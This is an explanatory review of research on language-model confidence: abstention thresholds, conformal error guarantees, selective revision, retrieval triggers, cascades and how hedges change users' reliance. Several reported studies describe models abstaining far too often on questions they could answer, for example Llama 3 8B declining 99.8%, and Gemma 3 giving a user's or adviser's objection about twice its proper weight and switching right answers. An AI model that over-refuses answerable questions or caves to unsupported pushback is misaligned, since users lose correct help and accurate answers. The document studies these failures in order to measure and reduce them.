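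### Do models act on their own confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects the decision to abstain. GPT-4o answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice, then was given them again with an extra option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round, taken from recalibrated token probabilities, was the best predictor of abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty or any other factor they tried. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

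To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on 28.2% of questions without this change. Pushing the activations strongly towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and pushing them towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed about two-thirds of the effect to changes in the model's confidence and about a quarter to changes in how it acted on a given level of confidence.

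A weakness of this experiment is how the researchers found the direction for high confidence. They compared cases by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option. The direction may therefore include a tendency to abstain, in which case steering the model along it would change how often the model abstains even if confidence had no influence.

GPT-4o also made poor use of the option to abstain. Without it, the model answered 63.7% of the questions correctly and 36.3% incorrectly. With it, the model answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly and abstained on the rest, so accuracy among the answers given rose only to 69.1%. The prompt probably encouraged too much caution, because it warned that some questions might have no correct choice, although all of them did.

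Telling a model to abstain below an exact confidence threshold didn't reliably fix this. GPT-4o abstained too often. When the threshold was 46%, it still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained too rarely, on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The prompt's wording was part of the reason. With 13 of 20 paraphrases, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

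In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty instead, telling ten models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the λ/(1 + λ) threshold to the models' stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from −0.80 to −0.12, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. A threshold can't make up for confidence that is far too high, such as Gemini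 3 Flash's, which averaged 89% on these questions with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50.

It is unclear why these models ignored the stakes while the four that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to them. The two studies used different models, questions and wording. Kalai and colleagues mainly offered partial credit for abstaining, whereas Wang and colleagues threatened a penalty for errors. The two schemes are mathematically equivalent. For example, 75% credit for abstaining gives the same confidence threshold as a penalty of 3. In a small check by Kalai and colleagues, penalties worked about as well as credit, so wording is probably not the whole explanation.

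The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks for a confidence, states the points for each outcome, and lists five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4. In general, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ, and abstaining earns γ, an answer is worth giving when its chance of being right exceeds (λ + γ)/(1 + λ), which is 70% here.

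In a separate test of the points, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers and gave 90% of its right ones. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves the ideal confidence threshold for answering above 99%, but the model's behaviour hardly changed: it withheld 47% of its wrong answers and gave 91% of its right ones. When the reward for abstaining was raised to 40, the model withheld 78% of its wrong answers but still gave 68% of its right ones, although abstaining was then always the better choice. The points seem to act as a general cue to be careful rather than as values the model uses to calculate whether to answer.

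The table shows GPT-5 mini's results per 100 questions on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. The figures are calculated from the coverage (the share of questions answered) and error rates that Zong and colleagues report.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45.3 | 51.7 | 3.0 | −6.4 | −109.8 |
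| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 22.6 | 6.4 | 71.0 | 16.2 | 3.4 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 38.2 | 18.2 | 43.6 | 20.0 | −16.4 |
| I-CALM | 36.4 | 20.0 | 43.6 | 16.4 | −23.6 |

With a penalty of 1, the confidence cut-off does best. With a penalty of 3, only the plain instruction to admit uncertainty beats never answering, though a stricter cut-off might do as well. Relying on that instruction is risky because it made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of the questions. I-CALM's results also varied by model. At equal coverage, its error rate was lower than the cut-off's for Llama (51.5% against 57.1%), but less than one point lower for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

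### How many right answers are lost?

A model's error rate on the questions it answers, often called its risk, is hard to interpret without its coverage, the share of questions it answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model has the lower risk, but the second might do equally well on its own most confident 5%, so a fair comparison measures both at the same coverage.

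Another way to judge a method is to divide the right answers it loses by the errors it avoids. This ratio is also the penalty for an error, measured in right answers, at which abstaining and answering score the same. If a method loses two right answers for every error it avoids, it helps only when the harm from an error outweighs the value of two right answers.

Two more experiments can be judged this way. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged the answers inconsistent. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the information needed to answer a question, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average was at least 90%. Those questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. The table gives losses and avoided errors per 100 questions, and the last column gives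 the ratio expected from random abstention.

| Model and method | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Lost per error avoided | Ratio at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, two answers must agree | 7 | 30 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same method | 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4, same method | 13 | 32 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, same method | 10 | 19 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 9 | 32 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
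| GPT-4o, offered an abstain option | 34 | 23 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Eleven models, rating the information needed | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

GPT-4o did little better than random. The eleven models also withheld more right answers than errors, but for a different reason. They were already right 87% of the time, so most of the answers they could withhold were correct. When errors are rare, even a method that is good at identifying them can lose many right answers for each error it catches. Şenol's method would be worth using only with a penalty above 2.

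### Setting the threshold outside the model

Models apply confidence thresholds unreliably, so an application can have the model always answer and then choose whether to show the answer. The main alternative is to train the model to abstain. TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with an outside threshold, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. When both answered the same share of questions, TruthRL gave fewer wrong answers because its training had also improved the answers themselves. It was no better at choosing what to withhold. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined, and 84.6% of those withheld by an outside threshold based on how much repeated answers differed in meaning.

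The researchers therefore trained the models only for accuracy and applied an outside threshold to a confidence estimate from the models' activations. Average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. The outside threshold is also easy to adjust, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage.

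An outside threshold can come with a limit on the error rate, even if the confidence score is badly calibrated. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set it using held-out questions with known answers:

1. The model answers the held-out questions, and each answer gets a confidence score and a mark of right or wrong.
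2. For each possible threshold, a program counts the answers that pass and the errors among them.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample.
4. It picks the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the bound within a chosen limit, such as 10%.

The simplest bound is

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of answers that pass and δ is the acceptable chance that the bound is too low. If 500 answers pass and 25 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%. With δ at 5%, the bound is 10.5%, just over the limit. A more exact calculation for counts of this kind gives about 7%, which is within it. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the limit is out of reach.

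The table shows how many answers survived with the more exact bound. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, while TriviaQA asks for free text.

| Model and questions | Error rate if it always answers | Coverage, 10% limit | Coverage, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 52% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 87% | 66% |
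| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 61% | 39% |
| Vicuna 13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 13% | 4% |

The two Qwen models start with almost the same error rate, but the larger one can answer far more questions within either limit, so its confidence scores must separate right answers from wrong ones much better. The figures for the 5% limit make the weaker models look better than they are, because they leave out the trials in which no threshold passed (34 of 100 for Qwen2.5-3B and 86 for Vicuna).

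To decide which answers to withhold or make less specific, an application can use any score that tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and found that a model's rating of the effort a task required often predicted errors better than its stated confidence did.

The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same mix as the held-out ones and the model and its settings stay the same. The limit applies to the average error rate, so errors may be much more common on some topics or for some groups of users. It also covers only what the marking counts as an error. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou accepted any answer that scored at least 0.6 for similarity to the reference answer, but a similar answer can still be false.

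Trying many thresholds on the same questions raises the chance that one passes by luck. The proof corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, but the experiments were run without that correction, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results. Average error rates were still below the limit in all but two cases, both with a 5% limit that the method could rarely meet.

### Removing doubtful claims

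If one date in a biography is doubtful, an application can remove just that date so the reader still gets the rest. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that splits a reply into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those below a threshold. Suppose a reply states that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 (score 0.95), in Kentucky (0.98), and in the city of Louisville (0.40). A threshold of 0.7 removes the city, which is wrong, and keeps the year and the state.

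They also set the threshold on held-out examples. For each example reply, they find the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims, both at that threshold and at all stricter ones. With 99 examples and a 10% limit on replies containing an error, they sort these thresholds and use the 90th lowest. If a new reply comes from the same source as the examples, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. The chosen threshold is strict enough for the first 90 positions, so the chance that it works for the new reply is at least 90%.

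With GPT-4, this kept most of the claims and raised the share of replies without a false claim. The share rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies, from 78% to 93% on a set of factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on maths problems.

Under this guarantee, a reply counts as correct even if the method has deleted every claim in it, so the error rate can be higher among replies that still have content. If the method deleted every claim in half of the replies, and 10% of all replies contained an error, then 20% of the replies with content would contain one. Dong and Shinnou's limit applies only to the answers that users see, so its percentage isn't comparable with this guarantee's.

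*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which extends the method to reasoning, explains that the original method also judges each claim separately. This works for a list of facts, but in a mathematical solution, deleting a doubtful middle step can leave later steps that are true but no longer follow from anything in the text.

### Giving a broader answer

Mohri and Hashimoto's approach also covers making answers less specific, because it counts a statement as right if the full correct answer implies it. Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "Kentucky" is right and "Louisville, Kentucky" is wrong. Making a wrong answer less specific can therefore make it right. "Wyoming" was wrong for the rodeo question, but "a state in the western US" would have been right.

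An application can use repeated answers to choose how specific to be. Suppose a model gives the date of an event ten times, answering 1884 four times, 1882 and 1886 twice each, and 1889 and 1879 once each. The estimate is 40% for "1884" but 90% for "in the 1880s". The simplest rule is to give the most specific answer whose estimate passes a threshold. If the threshold is 75%, the application gives the decade.

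That rule ignores how much less useful a broad answer is. If a right answer at some level of detail is worth v points instead of 1, it is worth giving only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(v + λ). The values in this example are arbitrary, and the penalty is 3:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Value if right | Threshold | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1884 | 40% | 1 | 75% | −1.40 |
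| In the 1880s | 90% | 0.5 | 86% | 0.15 |
| In the nineteenth century | 100% | 0.1 | 97% | 0.10 |

A broader answer is less useful, so it needs a higher chance of being right to be worth giving. This assumes that a wrong decade does as much harm as a wrong year. A wrong decade may do more, because users have less reason to check an answer that sounds cautious. Broadening also fails when the model makes the same large mistake every time. If all ten attempts put an event from the 1920s in the 1880s, the broader answer is as wrong as the exact one, and comparing the attempts won't reveal the error.

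## When does a second attempt improve a low-confidence answer?

Withholding or broadening a doubtful answer leaves the user without the exact answer they wanted. An application can instead look for a better answer by having the model rethink, searching for evidence, consulting a stronger model, or asking the user what they meant. But a second attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

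For the rodeo question, the full process could go like this:

1. The model drafts "Wyoming", and the application estimates a 20% chance that this is right.
2. The application compares the estimate with a trigger, such as 50%. Had the estimate been higher than that, it would have shown the draft and stopped.
3. It searches the web, and the model answers again with the results in its prompt. The new answer is "Idaho".
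4. The application estimates the chance that the new answer is right, which comes to 80%.
5. It chooses between the two answers and shows "Idaho". If both estimates were low, it could abstain or try another method, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Some of the methods below skip the last two steps and always use the new answer.

### When is revision worth the risk?

Suppose each answer in a group has a chance p of being right. If revision fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

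(1 − p)f − pb

Revision improves accuracy on average only when p, the chance that the first answer is right, is below f/(f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and b is the share of right answers it spoils. If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the break-even point is about 67%. Revising answers with a 40% chance of being right then raises accuracy by 8 percentage points, while revising answers with a 90% chance lowers it by 7.

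Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an equivalent formula and measured both rates for eleven models. On school maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 3.2% of its right ones, which gives a break-even point of 88%. Its first answers were right 93.6% of the time, so revising all of them lowered its accuracy to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B spoiled more of its right answers (8.3%), but it had many more errors to fix and fixed 44.9% of them, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

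Both rates depend on the prompt. The researchers tried three prompts with Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions. The last two columns apply the formula to their average rates.

| Prompt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even point | Change if 20% were right | Change if 70% were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 29.3% | 9.1% | 76% | +22 points | +2 points |
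| Stress confidence in right answers | 14.6% | 3.8% | 79% | +11 points | +2 points |
| Look for errors | 48.7% | 32.2% | 60% | +33 points | −8 points |

On these figures, an application should ask for harsh criticism only when confidence is very low. The calculation assumes the rates are the same at every level of confidence, which is doubtful. Confidence may be low because the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and then rethinking won't help much. It is safer to measure both rates on low-confidence answers alone, using questions with known answers.

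### Can a model correct itself without new evidence?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue against this kind of self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

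Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. That makes b zero, because the program never revises a right answer. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. A real application doesn't have the correct answers, so it can't use this method.

They also found two other explanations for reported gains. The first was extra computation. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses per problem, but a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%. The second was a poor initial prompt. In one writing task, the request to revise described the requirements more fully than the original request. With a fuller original request, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

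Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, replied that such experiments ignore confidence. They divided GPT-3.5's answers to 100 maths questions according to whether repeated attempts agreed, then told the model that each answer had problems and asked it to improve the answer. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 39.2% on the 13 questions with inconsistent answers, but fell from 82.8% to 77.4% on the 87 with consistent ones. Revising every answer lowered overall accuracy from 75.6% to 72.4%, while revising only the 13 inconsistent answers raised it to 77.1%. Thirteen questions are very few, but the pattern fits the formula's prediction.

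They then tested a prompt that told the model to maintain its answer if it was "very confident" and to update it otherwise. If the answer changed, another prompt asked the model to compare the two answers and give the better one. Across five sets of questions, this method raised the average accuracy of four models by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Telling the same models to find problems in their answers lowered their average accuracy by 2.6 to 17.1 points.

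These results conflict less than they seem to, because Huang and colleagues asked for a review of every answer, while the later prompt discourages changes to high-confidence answers. Leading questions don't fully explain the earlier failures, because accuracy also fell when Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect".

Better confidence estimates should make selective revision work better. Li and colleagues tested this with ConfTuner, their method for training models to state calibrated percentages. They told a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way to revise only answers with less than 50% confidence. Its accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, while the untrained model got slightly worse on both. The gains are small, perhaps because the trained model was still badly overconfident on HotpotQA, so many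 of its wrong answers would have stayed above 50%. The model also had to apply the threshold itself, which models often do unreliably.

Training a model to state its confidence may also affect its first attempt. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues trained models on confidence scores alone, with no examples of self-checking. The models still began to write longer answers that included self-checks when confidence was low, and shorter answers when it was high.

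### Tests on newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the test with five newer models. Each model revised all its answers without outside information. When the researchers pooled the models' results, revision helped on every set of tasks, but the size of the gain varied greatly.

The table shows some of the results. The last three columns are calculated from the shares of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Solving a logic puzzle means finding a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. The expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects.

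| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 37% |
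| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% | 22% |

Revision worked best on the logic puzzles, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. A model can go through the conditions one by one, so it rarely rejects a right answer. Within a varied set of reasoning tasks, revision also tended to help more on tasks whose answers two AI judges rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65).

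DeepSeek's large gain on the expert questions was possible only because so few of its first answers were right. The model changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, which resembles guessing again more than correcting errors. Changing too many answers can also lower a model's score. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

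Gemini 3 Pro rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one, but it also had less room to improve. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct their errors while reasoning, which leaves fewer for a separate revision to fix.

These results weaken the general claim that models can't correct themselves, but they don't resolve the objection about computation. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with voting among several fresh answers, which might have produced a larger gain from the same extra computation without any self-criticism.

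### Searching for evidence

More attempts by the same model don't help if it makes the same mistake each time, as DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. Agreement among the extra answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5, both well below that of stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues recommend using low confidence to trigger outside checks instead of treating agreement as evidence of truth.

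*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar rule for AI systems that write software. It recommends another attempt when an outside observation adds evidence, not merely because the last attempt failed. For example, a failed software test gives the model information that rereading its own code might not, though the test may reveal only a symptom and not the cause.

For factual questions, the outside evidence usually comes from a search. An early system that used confidence to decide when to search was FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built on a GPT-3.5 model. It writes an answer one sentence at a time:

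1. The model drafts the next sentence.
2. If no token in the draft has a probability below a set threshold, FLARE keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise, FLARE uses the draft to search for documents, and the model writes the sentence again with those documents in its prompt.

Using a draft answer as a search query can repeat the draft's mistakes. If the draft wrongly says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for that sentence may return misleading pages. FLARE therefore removes the low-probability words from the query or turns them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" On a set of two-step factual questions, removing the low-probability words raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%.

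On the same questions, the model's accuracy was 28.2% without any search and 39.4% with a single search at the start. On yes-or-no questions that need common sense, the single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE's accuracy on these questions dropped when it searched for more than about half of the sentences. Irrelevant documents can lead the model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have been right, so searching when confidence is high can lower accuracy.

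FLARE did not give significant gains on two other tasks, short conversations about factual topics and long explanations. It can search unnecessarily when a token has a low probability because there are several good ways to phrase the sentence, and it never searches in response to a confident error. It also doesn't choose between the draft and the new sentence at the end, so a sentence based on a bad search result can replace a good draft.

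### Passing the question to a stronger model

In a cascade, an application answers most questions with a cheap model and sends the doubtful ones to a stronger, more expensive one. If the stronger model answers from scratch and gets a share s of those questions right, the formula reduces to a gain of s − p.

A low p alone therefore doesn't show that a question is worth sending to a stronger model. Suppose the cheap model has a 30% chance of being right on each question in two groups. If the stronger model gets 80% of the first group right and 35% of the second, sending the questions to it raises accuracy by 50 percentage points in the first group and only 5 in the second. An application with a limited budget should send the first group, but it can't identify that group from the cheap model's confidence, which is the same for both.

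When only some answers can get a second attempt, better confidence estimates help choose which ones. Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence to select 100 to 400 of its answers for GPT-4o to improve. For the same number of selected answers, training Llama with ConfTuner raised accuracy by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and up to 5.5% on TruthfulQA. These are the largest gains across several selection sizes, so the typical gain was smaller.

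### What happens when someone disagrees?

A user may prompt a second attempt by saying that the answer is wrong. Experiments suggest that the model can then give too much weight to either its first answer or the user's objection.

In the main experiment of *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it another model's answer and how often that model was right, and asked for a final answer. They had made up the other model, which let them vary its advice freely. They showed Gemma its first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

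Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Merely showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence, measured from token probabilities, by about 21 points. In a separate test, researchers replaced Gemma's answers to very easy questions with wrong ones. Gemma usually corrected the wrong answers, which suggests that it wasn't simply copying what it was shown.

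Gemma also reacted too strongly to opposing advice. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so it should keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as this rule implies. In the example, that would take it from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch. Supporting advice had close to the right effect, at about 1.1 times the ideal change.

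Gemma could change its answer even when the advice was no better than a coin toss. If an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Showing the first answer made switching less common, but after correcting for the confidence boost from seeing it, the researchers found that Gemma still gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight.

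GPT-4o showed the same two biases. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also favoured its visible answer, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. These models are old, and the advice was presented as coming from an AI system, so a user's objection could have a larger or smaller effect.

The experiment suggests that when a user objects without giving evidence, the application can ask the model the original question again, without showing it the first answer or the objection, and compare the two answers. When Gemma was shown neither its first answer nor any advice, its final confidence almost exactly matched the ideal calculation. If the user provides evidence, such as a source, the application should include it with the question, as it would a search result.

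If a model keeps its answer when asked to reconsider, that is some evidence that the answer is right. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models which kept their answers tended to be more accurate, but that the wording of the request strongly affected how often they switched. An application that relies on this signal should therefore always use the same wording, and should not treat a user's own challenge as the test.

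### Asking the user what they meant

Sometimes confidence is low because the question has several meanings. The answer to "Where do the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games?" could be a city, a sports complex or a stadium. The system can find out which one the user wants by asking, but not by rethinking its answer. In the FLARE experiments, a short hint about what was ambiguous raised the system's score on such questions from 41.3% to 46.2%. The rodeo question is clear, so asking the user about it would only cause delay.

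Clarifying questions can also make users less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one lock would take two weeks to install when the user needed it within a week.

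| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because participants who had answered questions received recommendations that followed the preferences they had just expressed, while the other group's recommendations followed preferences chosen at random. Participants who had answered questions pointed out the fault explicitly in 30% of faulty recommendations, compared with 38% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

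There was clearer evidence that a clarifying question can make people less likely to notice a fault on the same topic. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another topic. They also pointed out the fault less often when the assistant had asked about its topic (23% against 37%).

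The researchers wrote the faults into the recommendations in advance, so the experiment couldn't show how many errors clarifying questions prevent, but it gives a rough idea of how many they would need to prevent. If users accept 52% of faulty answers after clarifying questions and 39% without them, the questions must reduce the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter for users to accept fewer of them overall.

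## How does stated confidence change what users believe, check and decide?

A user who reads "I'm only about 60% sure" might trust the answer less, reject it, look it up, or carry on as before. Experiments with users measure these effects separately. Trust is how accurate or reliable the user thinks the AI is. Agreement is how often the user's final answer matches the AI's. Checking means opening a source or searching the web, and decision accuracy is how often the user's final answer is right.

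A change in one of these doesn't guarantee a change in the others. Accepting a wrong answer from an AI is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. A warning that makes people reject more answers reduces the first but may increase the second. If an AI answers yes-or-no questions and a share a of its answers are right, then

decision accuracy = a × (agreement when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (1 − agreement when the AI is wrong)

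Suppose a warning makes users 10 percentage points less likely to agree with an AI's answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Decision accuracy doesn't change if half of the AI's answers are right, but it falls by 8 points if 90% are right.

### Wrong answers with no sign of doubt

Advice that shows no doubt can stop people from admitting they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was rarely sensible.

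In one experiment with 310 people, participants without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined only 3%. Anyone who asked saw one of three stored answers. All 18 stored answers are plain statements, for instance that the team "wears blue uniforms", with no score, hedge or warning. The experiments therefore show the effect of confident-sounding advice, but not whether a confidence cue would have reduced it.

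In another experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the results per 100 questions. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the other two figures.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27 | 38 | 35 |
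| AI, no payment | 7 | 92 | 1 |
| No AI, payment | 27 | 34 | 39 |
| AI, payment | 14 | 79 | 7 |

Under the payment rule, people with the AI lost an average of about 6 cents a question, while people without it lost less than 1 cent. Payment doubled the accuracy of people with the AI, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

The 7% accuracy of unpaid people with the AI is close to what they would have scored by copying every answer. The marking scheme accepted one stored answer, that a cartoon turtle was green, so someone who copied every answer would average about 6% from that question alone. People with the AI were also more confident in their answers. In a third experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

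Users of a good assistant would probably see fewer errors. Stronger models got most of the film questions right, and it makes sense for people to answer more questions when the advice they get is usually right. The researchers also counted a tentative reply such as "green?" as an answer, so their figures don't show who was openly guessing.

### Hedges can make people more careful

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges reduce overreliance on AI. They gave 404 US crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, but one group had no AI help. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search tool, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge instead of a plain yes or no. The hedges were first-person for one group, such as "I'm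 not sure, but it seems to me", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Reported using a web search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |
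| Final answer right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

For the group without AI, agreement is how often people reached the AI's answer on their own. Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and confidence in it, and raised decision accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed all three in the same directions, but those differences could be due to chance, as could the differences in searching between the groups with AI. Within the first-person group, however, people reported searching more when an answer was hedged (34%) than when it was not (23%).

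The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. The gain in accuracy must therefore have come from people taking more care.

People who saw first-person hedges were also somewhat more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, they got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. The figure was also 33% in the impersonal group, so impersonal hedges seem to have made people careful only about the answers that contained them.

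One possible reason is that people take "I'm not sure" as a sign of a weakness in the system. In the first-person group, 21% of people attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. First-person hedges also reduced people's desire to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

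Hedges had a cost when the AI was right:

| Type of hedge | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, unhedged and hedged | Accuracy when the AI was right, unhedged and hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 44% → 52% | 92% → 89% |
| Impersonal | 33% → 48% | 95% → 83% |

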